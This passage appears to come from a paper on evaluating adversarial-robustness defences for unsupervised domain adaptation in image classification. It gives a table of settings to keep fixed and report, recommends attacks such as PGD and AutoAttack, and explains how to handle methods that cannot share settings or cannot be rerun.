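A fair comparison keeps everything the same except the defence, and reports enough for someone else to repeat it.

| Part of the test | Keep the same for every method | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Domains, splits, and whether adaptation may use the test images | Number of test images, and whether accuracy is an average over images or over categories |
| Model | Network, starting weights, UDA algorithm, augmentation | Any extra models or data that a method needs |
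| Training | Number of iterations, training budget, number of hyperparameter settings tried | Training attack and computing time |
| Selection | Rule for choosing the final model | Whether the rule uses target labels |
| Attack | Test budgets on pixels before normalisation, true labels, inference mode, the tested model's own gradients | Step size, steps, random starts, and accuracy under each attack and jointly |
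| Uncertainty | At least three training runs | Every run's result and the sampling error |

The attacks should include PGD, with enough steps to converge on every method, and AutoAttack, on at least a random sample of the images. FGSM and MI-FGSM add little computation and allow comparisons with older results. Every table should also include an undefended model. If that model keeps more than a few per cent of its accuracy on photographs under the strongest attack, the evaluator should look for a fault before comparing the defences.

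Some methods don't fit the rule of changing only the defence. RFA needs robust ImageNet models, and masking is part of SRoUDA's design. For each such method, the evaluator can report one result under the shared settings, as far as the method allows, and another under the settings its developers recommend. The first helps to show which training procedure works better, and the second is closer to what a user would get.

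If a method cannot be rerun because its code or weights are unavailable, the evaluator can repeat the older paper's test on the new method, as Lo and Patel did. If that is also impossible, the published figures should go in a separate table that lists the attack, budget, network and UDA algorithm for each.
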